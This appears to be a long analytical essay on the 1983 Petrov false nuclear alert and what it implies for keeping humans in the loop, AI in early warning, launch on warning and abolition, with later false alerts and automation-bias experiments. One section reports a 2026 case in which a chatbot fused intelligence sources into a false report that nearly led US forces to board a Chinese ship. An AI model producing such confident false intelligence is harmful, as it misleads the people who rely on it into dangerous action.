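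Reagan's diary supports only part of NTI's claim. He wrote that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed", in an extract that Cassandra Williams (2018) quotes, but he concluded that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. Three years later in Reykjavik, he and Gorbachev came very close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, as Hoffman (2026) recounts in *The Brink of War*. *The Day After* may have contributed to that change, but the diary entry does not show it. Drezner (2026), in *The brutal, powerful legacy of Threads*, judged that the even bleaker British film *Threads* (1984) had less effect on opinion and policy when it came out.

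There is no comparable evidence for *The Man Who Saved the World* or *Artificial Escalation*, and nothing connects either film to a change in policy. *Artificial Escalation* cannot have prompted the 2023 bill, because Markey and his colleagues introduced the bill almost three months before the film was released.

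## The policy claims, tested against what happened in 1983

People cite the 1983 alert in support of five policies:

- No machine may launch nuclear weapons by itself.
- People must stay in the assessment of warnings.
- States should keep AI out of early warning.
- Leaders need more time to decide, and states should give up launch on warning.
- States should abolish nuclear weapons.

Each of these policy claims depends on premises beyond the story itself, about how Soviet command worked, how other officers would have behaved or what a future machine would do. The record supports some of those premises much better than others.

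### Machines and the power to launch

The usual argument against letting a computer launch nuclear missiles by itself is that in 1983 a computer reported an attack that was not happening, and it would have fired the missiles if it had controlled them. The claim that it would have fired assumes a computer that launches on a warning alone.

In 1983, neither the Oko computer nor Petrov could launch anything, so accounts that present the night as a test of launch authority misstate the facts. The Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, for example, wrongly states that procedures "required Petrov to authorize a retaliatory launch".

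Even the automatic Dead Hand that Soviet planners discussed would not have launched that night if it had kept the reserve command post's conditions, because sunlight on clouds could not have caused nuclear explosions or a loss of contact with the leadership. The episode is therefore evidence against one design, a machine that fires on a warning. The computer rated its false report "highest", and any launcher connected to it would have acted on that report.

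The American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued for an AI backstop close to that design, as Andersen discusses in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. They worry that newer missiles leave a president too little time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the command system before any order goes out. A machine certain to retaliate would remove that hope.

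The backstop cannot be both fast and sure. If it waits for nuclear explosions, an error like the one in 1983 cannot trigger it, but people at a protected reserve post could then do the same job, as Soviet personnel would have done. If it fires earlier, it depends entirely on sensors. Andersen expects a strong temptation to automate and an even greater danger in doing so.

Singer objects that leaders would never hand over the launch decision anyway, which makes a ban seem unnecessary but not wrong. In his article for AI Frontiers he adds that even contemplating the change would end an elected leader's career, and that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". If he is right, governments would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban. Scharre is less sure that restraint will last. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he told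 Luisa Rodriguez that competition might force militaries to hand control to machines, although he was discussing warfare in general and expected the shift to take decades.

The ban has wide support that does not depend on the Petrov case. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, took the Lima statement as a sign of growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. He is a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, so he is not hostile to the technology.

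### People and the assessment of warnings

Petrov's job was to assess a warning, so the episode bears most directly on the policy of keeping people in that job. Scharre pointed out that Petrov could draw on knowledge the computer lacked.

A general rule drawn from this assumes that other officers would do as well as Petrov. In *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania imagined an officer in his place "who simply trusted the early warning system" and thought the result could have been worldwide thermonuclear war. She meant this as a warning about relying on machines, but the officer in her example is also a human in the loop.

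An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) ignores this difficulty. It claims Petrov "proved" that a human being must second-guess any machine's decision. He showed that second-guessing can work, but one success cannot show whether it usually does.

The officer also needs information to base a judgment on. On the Lawfare podcast, Keating asked what a human in the loop amounts to if the human gets all their information from AI. Petrov had sources besides the computer's conclusion, which an officer who sees only a probability on a screen would lack.

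Critics of the rule can also point out that doubting a warning system carries risks. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how people tend to trust a technology more than its quality warrants at first, and less than it warrants later. The article calls the later period a "trust gap". Petrov was right to distrust his system, but an officer with the same habits and a much better system might dismiss a real attack.

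The best reply is that two assessments are safer than one if they fail for different reasons, which does not require people to be better detectors than machines. Sunlight could mislead the Oko software, but it had no effect on Petrov's idea of what a first strike would look like. This is a good argument for involving a person who has separate information and enough time to use it, but a weak one for having a person merely approve the machine's output.

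### Three wordings applied to the night

Governments and legislators have described the human role in different ways, and applying their texts to the Soviet procedure of 1983 makes the differences clear. The 2023 bill would have banned spending on certain uses of autonomous weapons systems. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, covers actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the Lima statement affirmed human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

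The table shows which texts would require a human role at each step.

| Step in the 1983 procedure | The bill's ban on funds | "Informing and executing" | "The decision to use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer reports launches | No | Yes, if the step is "critical" | No |
| The duty officer judges the report | No | Yes, if the step is "critical" | No |
| Command posts assess the warning and pass it up | No | Yes, if the step is "critical" | No |
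| Leaders issue the preliminary command | No, since it launches nothing | Yes | Doubtful |
| Leaders decide whether to fire | Only if the system that decides also launches or picks targets | Assumes that a leader decides | Yes |
| Missile forces carry out the order | Yes, if an autonomous weapons system would do it | Yes | No |

Suppose a computer program had replaced Petrov and reported an attack to the next command post. The U.S. Senate bill would have allowed this, because the program would not have launched a weapon or selected a target. The Lima statement would also have allowed it, as long as Andropov and his colleagues still decided whether to fire. Only the 2022 wording covers a warning officer's job, because an officer who assesses an alert is informing the decision.

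Even that wording might not protect the duty officer's job. If Podvig is right, the alarm went up the chain automatically and officers at several higher posts assessed it again. A government could then argue that no single duty officer was "critical", and that it had kept its promise by leaving people at the later steps. It could use the same argument to remove the person at any other post.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) raises a slightly different problem because it promises a human "in the loop" for the same actions. Petrov was arguably not in the loop, since he probably could not hold back the computer's message. On a strict reading, the Soviet arrangement therefore failed the American standard at the step people now cite in favour of that standard. On a looser reading it passed, but then a state could meet the standard by employing someone whose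 advice arrives after the alarm.

### Would any algorithm have reported an attack?

RIA Novosti quoted Putin as saying that "any algorithm" would have classified the five launches as an unambiguous reason to strike back. An algorithm's classification would depend on its rules, and it is easy to write rules that give different answers.

One possible rule treats any launch report that passes all the reliability checks as an attack. The rule reports an attack when applied to that night's data. The Oko software followed roughly this rule, so Putin is right about the program that was actually running.

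Another rule is to report an attack only if the number of missiles exceeds some threshold, say fifty. It would have rejected the 1983 alert for Petrov's main reason, that the alert showed too few missiles. But it would also reject a real attack with few missiles, such as a small strike aimed at the leadership in Moscow.

A designer could also require two kinds of sensor to agree. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars, which would have picked up incoming missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. A program that waited for the radars would also have rejected the alert, but it would have lost much of the extra time the satellites were meant to provide.

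A more elaborate program might weigh probabilities. Suppose it first treated an attack and a fault as equally likely, and its designers had estimated that a fault was a hundred times more likely than a real first strike to produce a report of five missiles. It would then put the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly a report of so few missiles should have suggested a fault. Petrov's own estimate of the chance of an attack was much higher, at 50-50.

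So Putin's "any" is wrong, but a related argument is better. A person can sometimes apply a consideration that nobody thought to program, which matters a great deal in a new situation. The threshold rule is obvious now, but the designers of the Soviet system had apparently not written it into the software. Petrov, who according to Russia Matters spent most of his time fine-tuning that software, knew a reason for doubt that the program did not use.

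That argument worked well against the software of 1983, but it is weaker against present AI models, which do not need a programmer to list every consideration in advance. Brookings, which called an AI's likely conclusion "anyone's guess", had a better-supported position than Putin. Researchers can test how such models behave in a simulated crisis.

### Keeping AI out of early warning

The argument for excluding AI from early warning is incomplete without a comparison between AI and the alternative. In 1983 the alternative was conventional software, and it failed. Parke (2023) writes that nuclear history is "rife with near-misses" in which a human trusted their own judgement instead of a machine's information. If those cases are a reason to exclude machines, they are also a reason to exclude ordinary computers, and nobody proposes to run an early warning system without those.

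Some of the facts are even an argument for more capable warning systems. In the Brookings account, the sensors were not "smart" enough to recognise reflected sunlight. Software trained to recognise such reflections might have done better. The Soviet remedy was apparently to add another satellite with a different view, which also made the system more capable. A state that wants fewer false alerts could reasonably ask whether AI would help.

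The best answer to this concerns how people correct the machine when it is wrong. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's website, starts from the point that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so cannot be certain that its assessment is right. Messmer has the same worry about neural networks.

Messmer and Singer also noted the shortage of training data. The article in the Texas National Security Review contrasts a calculator that splits a restaurant bill with an algorithm that identifies missile launches but was trained on too little data and might be open to hacking. Too much confidence does little harm with the calculator but could do a great deal with the algorithm.

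These are good reasons for caution, but none of them requires a complete ban. A government that used AI to sort satellite data could still show officers the original images, keep a separate warning system that does not use AI, and train crews to ask whether a reported attack makes military sense. The 1983 record supports these safeguards, but it does not show that AI would make a false alert more likely. People who want AI kept out of early warning altogether need other evidence.

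### More time, and no launch on warning

People who can wait will usually learn that an alert is false when no warheads arrive, as Petrov did. The danger comes from a plan that requires leaders to act before then.

Advocates of giving up launch on warning tend to use the popular version of the story, in which the Soviet Union was ready to fire based on the satellite report. If that version is right, the episode shows how dangerous the policy is. Their case also holds if Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions. The episode would then be an example of waiting working, because a serious false alert occurred at a tense moment and the procedure gave the leaders no reason to fire before the mistake became obvious.

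This is the only one of the five policies that both versions support. The support is still indirect, because nobody outside the General Staff knows how seriously its officers took the alert or whether they would have followed the plan after a more convincing one.

Western governments accept part of the argument. In their 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that they continue to adopt procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their response. In the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon said that American sensors are redundant enough to give high confidence that they will detect and characterise an attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios there would be time for full deliberation. The Soviet computer also assigned high confidence to its false warning, but the Americans rely on several kinds of sensor, which Petrov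 lacked in the first minutes.

The United States has nevertheless kept the option of launching during an attack, and the Pentagon objects to lowering the alert level of its land-based missiles. It argues that this could harm crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. If missiles need hours or days to become ready, an enemy has a stronger incentive to destroy them before then. A state might also raise its readiness during a crisis to coerce its opponent, who could easily mistake this for preparation to attack.

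That is a serious objection to taking missiles off alert, but a much weaker one to deciding not to launch on warning, because a government can keep its missiles ready and still plan to wait. Kimball asks for "concrete steps" away from plans for prompt retaliation, which could include either approach.

Rivals cannot verify a promise to wait, and leaders could abandon it in a few minutes. Waiting is also safer for some countries than for others. The Pentagon can say that its forces can withstand an initial attack because many of them are at sea. A state that keeps most of its weapons in silos an enemy can hit has more to lose by waiting, and so has the most reason to build a system that could turn a false alert into a war.

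### Abolition

Fihn and Parke used Petrov's case to argue for eliminating nuclear weapons. Their argument holds only if false alerts will keep happening, one will eventually lead to war, no lesser reform would reduce the danger enough, and a world without nuclear weapons would be safer in other respects.

The first of these depends on the yearly chance of a nuclear war through a false alert, which cannot be estimated from a single night. A yearly chance of 1 per cent would mean about a 39 per cent chance of at least one such war over fifty years, while a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent would mean about half of 1 per cent. The 1983 alert is compatible with either rate, and estimates of the risk that night depend heavily on how one reads the Soviet procedure. Podvig's account suggests that the risk was lower than most campaigners assume.

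A low probability of nuclear war does not defeat the argument for abolition, because the harm would be so large. Parke writes that even a regional nuclear war would kill hundreds of thousands of people directly and threaten billions with starvation through its effects on the climate. Someone who accepts those figures can favour abolition even if they think the 1983 alert came nowhere near a war.

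Defenders of nuclear deterrence answer that the weapons also prevent wars. The three Western governments wrote in 2022 that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should "deter aggression and prevent war". If they do, abolition would remove the risk of a false alert but add a risk of large conventional wars, during which a country might rush to build the weapons again. The Petrov incident doesn't show which of these risks is greater.

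Campaigners can reply that the evidence for deterrence has a similar weakness. Nuclear-armed states have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but that is a single case, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the weapons or how much was luck. The three governments do not reject abolition in principle. In the same paper they commit to working towards conditions for "ultimate elimination", and mention the unsolved problems of verifying it and preventing the weapons from re-emerging. The disagreement is largely about whether disarmament must wait for those conditions.

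The facts of 1983 support a plan to wait more specifically than they support abolition. Slower procedures, better sensors and sceptical officers would all have dealt with that fault. The better reason for abolition is that it would also remove the faults nobody has foreseen.

### What one case can prove

Several of these arguments depend on p, the proportion of false alerts that duty officers would reject, as Petrov did. A simple calculation shows how much we can infer about p from his example.

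Suppose an observer starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. One officer then rejects one false alert. That event is more likely if p is high, so the observer should shift some belief towards higher values. The resulting probability density is 2p, which has a mean of 2/3.

The true rate could still be far from this average. Under that density, the chance that the rate lies below any value x is x squared, so the central 95 per cent of the probability runs from about 0.16 to about 0.99. Petrov's case rules out only a rate of zero, so someone who knew nothing else could still reasonably think that officers reject only one false alert in six, or practically all of them.

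If p is the same for every officer and alert, the same model gives a 2/3 chance that officers would reject the next false alert, but only a 1/6 chance that they would reject all of the next ten. A country that wants to be safe for decades needs its officers to reject a long run of false alerts.

This calculation assumes that the public would have heard about the case whether the officer had accepted or rejected the alert. Suppose, at the other extreme, that only rejected alerts could ever become known, because accepting one would start a war that left nobody to report it. Any false alert that people heard about would then be one that an officer had rejected, however often officers reject them. An observer would therefore learn nothing about p from hearing about a rejection, and the prior would stay unchanged, with a mean of 1/2 and a central 95 per cent interval from 0.025 to 0.975.

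The truth probably lies between these extremes. If accepted alerts were half as likely to become known as rejected ones, the mean would be about 0.63. By Podvig's account, wrongly confirming the 1983 alert would not have caused a war, because the General Staff would have waited, so the mistake could have come out later in someone's memoirs. But the Soviet Union kept such matters secret, and journalists and award committees have less reason to look for an officer who was wrong when nothing happened. If alarms reached the General Staff as regularly as Podvig says, officers must have handled many of them, and the public knows almost nothing about how they did so.

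In the most dramatic version of the story, a wrong report from Petrov would certainly have led to nuclear war. If so, his success is the only outcome anyone could be discussing now, and it is no evidence that officers are reliable. The less likely a wrong report was to lead to war, the stronger the evidence his decision provides about other officers.

An officer who rejected every alert would have a perfect p but would be useless, because he would also reject a real attack. To judge whether people improve a warning system, one also needs to know the proportion of real attacks that officers correctly confirm. No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so there is no historical data on that proportion. Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an enemy that began with five missiles.

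Someone with other evidence can use a better prior than the uniform one. Podvig's remarks on the operators' mistrust of Oko might lead an observer to believe that about 80 per cent of officers would reject a false alert, and to hold that belief as firmly as if eight officers in ten cases had done so. Adding Petrov's case would raise the estimate only to 82 per cent. His case has more influence on people who know little about other warning officers.

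### Conscience

Some writers see more in the episode than evidence of how often people assess warnings correctly. A writer in the Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano (2024), proposed that it should become a "paradigm" for every discussion of AI in war. The article quotes Pope Francis on the need for human oversight of weapon systems and says that Petrov's decision "defied protocols". On this reading, a person in the bunker has a moral sense that no machine can have.

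Other writers think this kind of account romanticises the human conscience. A Vox essay on militarised AI made that complaint in November 2023. Heller (2023), a scholar of international law, argued in more detail in the Harvard National Security Journal that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised person, when real soldiers misperceive things, tire, panic and take revenge.

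Defenders of the moral objection have answered that it does not depend on people being ideal. They argue that a machine should not decide to kill, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier, because it has no experiences of its own, is not sensitive to vulnerability and has no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death.

Their answer is coherent, but it makes Petrov's example unnecessary. If an objection holds however well machines perform, a case in which a person performed better does not strengthen it. Petrov's own account does not fit the moral reading very well either, since most of the reasons he gave for doubting the alert were technical.

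An early-warning officer should report whether an attack is happening. If he denied an attack because he could not bear the consequences, he would deceive the leaders who depend on him. Conscience matters later, in deciding whether to strike back. Nobody faced that decision on 26 September 1983, so the episode cannot show how a person would make it. People, not computers, had decided a few weeks earlier to shoot down the Korean airliner.

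## Other false alerts and intelligence errors

American warning screens falsely showed Soviet attacks in November 1979 and again in the early summer of 1980. Staff rejected these alarms mainly because other sensors had detected nothing. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia. Campaigners cite these alerts less often than the 1983 one, perhaps because none of them has a central character like Petrov. The Able Archer case in the Brookings article does have a hero, Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general who advised against responding when Soviet forces readied real warheads during the exercise.

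### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same information appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the President, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a commentary on declassified documents.

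Pentagon officials told reporters that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. Technicians had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation had somehow entered the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

According to documents later released by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion about them. The warning satellites and radars reported no launches. Petrov's best reason for doubt was that five missiles were too few for a first strike. That reasoning would not have helped here, because the software was designed to imitate a full-scale attack.

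The best-known part of the story is also the least certain. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, recounted in his memoirs what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, had told him. In this account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski knew the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he waited for confirmation before calling him. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom called a third time to say the other warning systems showed nothing.

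In this account, Brzezinski did not act as Petrov did. He was right to ask for confirmation, but he was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he told Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off before sensor data led him to stop.

The National Security Archive dated the calls Brzezinski received to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dated them to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 missiles fits neither alert well, since the screens showed 1,400 in the first and at most 200 in the second. Brzezinski may have combined the two. As in Petrov's case, documents support the account of the technical failure, but the most dramatic details depend on one man's memory.

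NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages to the other command centres, with zeros where the number of launched missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, some of the zeros became twos, so the messages falsely reported 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. The Pentagon blamed a failed chip worth 46 cents and a badly designed message. According to The Black Vault's *false nuclear attack warning june 3 1980*, a page in a private archive of released government records, the strange sequence on the screens, from 2 to 0 to 200, alerted operators to the error.

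Bomber crews nevertheless went to their aircraft and started the engines. The President's command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off, and NORAD, whose staff had apparently learned from 1979, launched no fighters. Commanders went no further because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

On 6 June, while NORAD was running the computers to find the fault, almost identical data appeared again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that officials handled the second alarm without the conference call that commanders had held after the first to assess a possible attack. Some crews started their engines again, but the command aircraft did not move.

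After a computer failure caused a false alert, Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, warned him that another malfunction might someday cause another. Brown argued that the country must keep its confidence in "the human element of our missile attack warning system", and saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step. This was an early official argument for keeping a human in the loop.

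Brown had reason for some confidence, since staff had stopped each alert well short of a launch. But they had sensor readings that showed no attack to compare with the false ones. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, pointed out that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, the sensors would have detected real launches, and nervous officials might have sent up the bombers or done something worse. Bruce Blair thought American planners had weakened the older requirement to confirm that an attack was real when they made launching under attack part of their war plans in the late 1970s.

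The precautions were also dangerous because Soviet officers who saw American aircraft taking off or preparing to do so could have raised their own alert. When reporters asked in 1980 about such a chain reaction, an unnamed US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter after the 1979 alert that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

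These alerts have recently entered the debate about AI. *那6分钟，人类曾差点毁于核战争……* ("Those six minutes in which nuclear war nearly destroyed humanity"), a 2026 piece in the Chinese history column 馒头说, retells them as a reason never to give machines the final decision. Even in this novelistic version, NORAD's staff discover that one machine is wrong by checking it against raw satellite and radar data from others that are right. That supports having separate sensors at least as much as it supports human judgement.

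### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

The alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the others. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket could see that it would not land in Russia. They also had satellites watching the American missile fields, which detected no launches, and there was no political crisis to make an attack likely.

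No single officer is known for having doubted the warning in this episode. The public account comes from officials' statements and press reports, without declassified documents like those available for 1979 and 1980, and some specialists doubt that Russia ever came near a launch decision. Yeltsin may have wanted to show that his command system worked. The clearest failure was administrative, since nobody passed on a letter that would have let the radar crews identify what they were looking at.

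The small number of missiles would have been poor evidence of a false alarm in this case. Russian planners feared that an American attack might open with a single missile, which would explode high in the atmosphere to disable radars and communications before the main strike.

### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

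An analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which circulated widely (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

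Two of CNN's sources said that armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper into the report", in CNN's words as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They discovered the chatbot's role in it and its mistake about the cargo, and called off the operation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the analyst found the error, but CNN's wording attributes the discovery to other officials.

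CNN did not report what made those officials look again. If a rule required them to check the source of any report before acting on it, the system worked, though dangerously late. If someone happened to become suspicious, the outcome depended more on luck. CNN also could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

An armed boarding of a Chinese ship over a false accusation would have been a serious provocation. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's estimate, and Washington and Beijing would have had to make several more decisions before a boarding led to a war, let alone a nuclear one.

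US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general examine the incident. Their letter, which cites press reports as its basis, refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a falsehood made up by an AI model.

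In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) used the ship incident to question the comfort people take from Petrov. He wrote that people who want a human in the loop presumably imagine someone like Petrov. In the ship incident, no machine had authority to act. People used AI to reach a false belief and then nearly acted on it themselves. The Lima statement would not have applied, because humans made every decision and none concerned nuclear weapons.

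Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. They passed on conclusions without explaining, or even asking, where the data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about what it is based on.

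Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible but unproven, because he acknowledges that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. If the analyst had no contrary evidence to override and never looked for any, the fault was carelessness, which is slightly different from automation bias and might need a different remedy.

His larger argument, that a person's presence in the process guarantees little, holds. But in this incident, unnamed officials played a role like Petrov's by questioning the report. They succeeded because they could examine the evidence behind the AI's conclusion.

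### Separate sources and shared ones

The cases differ in whether Petrov's main reason for doubt would have worked, and in whether anyone had separate evidence to consult.

| Case | What the alarm reported | Were there too few missiles for a first strike? | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | 1,400 missiles | No | Satellites and radars, within minutes |
| June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200 | Yes at 2, doubtful at 200 | Satellites and radars |
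| September 1983 | 5 missiles | Yes | None in the first minutes |
| January 1995 | 1 rocket | Doubtful, since planners feared a single opening shot | Satellites, and Norway's notice if anyone had passed it on |
| Spring 2026 | Nuclear components on a ship | Does not apply | The underlying intelligence, which officials checked late |

Petrov had to rely on judgement because he had no data from a second sensor in time. In false alerts where a second sensor was available, it did not matter much whether the duty officer was unusually sceptical. A state that wants to repeat the outcome of 1983 therefore gains more from independent sources of evidence than from looking for such officers, though it still needs someone who will consult that evidence.

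Separate warning systems can make simultaneous false alerts rare, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that two systems each raise three false alerts a year, that each alert lasts ten minutes, and that the faults are unconnected. Two alerts overlap if one starts within ten minutes before or after the other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600 minutes. The expected number of overlaps is 3 × 3 × 20 / 525,600 a year, or about one in 2,900 years. This result depends entirely on the faults being unconnected.

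Sources that seem independent are often connected. In 1979 three command centres showed the same attack, which might have looked like confirmation, but all three were displaying the same false data. The chatbot's answer about the Chinese ship had a similar weakness. Because it drew on public information and signals intelligence, a reader might have assumed that two kinds of source agreed, when a single program had combined them and drawn the conclusion. Sending the report to more people did not add evidence.

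If a government used the same AI model to analyze satellite data, analyze radar data and write the summary for its leaders, it would create this problem on a larger scale, because each stage might repeat the same mistake while appearing to confirm the others.

### Errors that nobody caught

None of the four nuclear alerts led to war. To the extent that only rejected alerts become known, however, the four together are no better evidence than Petrov's case alone that people and sensors handle false alerts reliably.

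The record also leaves out many errors that people caught. The public knew about the alerts of 3 and 6 June 1980 for years before declassified papers revealed another on 28 May. In 1979 officials told The New York Times that the false warning that year had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote at the time that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. The checks have therefore succeeded more often than the famous cases suggest, but some failures that came closer to disaster may also remain secret.

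In conventional war, people have approved errors that nobody caught in time. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. He also describes the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data probably caused the error, and the role of the military's AI targeting software is still in dispute.

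No known nuclear warning error has led to a strike like the one that hit the school in Minab. The checks on nuclear warnings may be better, or they may have had far fewer chances to fail. NORAD's computers produced four known false alerts in the seven months from November 1979, while American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the day they hit the school.

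## Experiments on people and AI models in simulated crises

The known false alerts are too few, and the record of them is too selective, to show how often people catch a machine's mistake. Researchers have tried to measure this in experiments with members of the public, army cadets and people playing presidents or cabinet ministers. They have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded when the models chose nuclear weapons.

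### People who receive a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-recognition task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a military aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right.

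Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, about 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Petrov, who worked on the Oko software, would belong in the most knowledgeable group. An officer who had taken a short course on a new warning system might belong in the middle.

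Switching is not always a mistake, because the adviser was often right. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so the switching rate measures how much they relied on it but not whether they relied on it too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with people closer to Petrov's profession, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct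 AI advice at about the same rate, 44 per cent for the cadets and 45 per cent for the comparison group.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the AI was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted people about half the time. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, that makes about 780 rounds, but they report 1,592. The same calculation gives about 262 rounds for the cadets, but they report 516. They seem to have counted every easy round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

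The finding on wrong advice is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues separately analysed only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The predicted chance of following the AI was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but so could West Point's selection of its cadets, or the fact that they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar.

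The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it is if the description is accurate. In 1983 the computer rated the reliability of its own false report as "highest", so Petrov had to doubt the rating as well as the report.

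More accurate machines may make this harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Oko had given enough false alarms to keep its operators wary. A much better system might give one false alarm in ten years, and its crew would have good reason to believe it.

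Rejecting a correct machine judgment is also dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes overrode a correct computer identification and shot down an Iranian airliner. The aircraft experiments cannot show what people miss when a machine gives no warning. Their participants also faced no consequences for wrong answers, and none had spent months learning the system's faults.

### People who play the president

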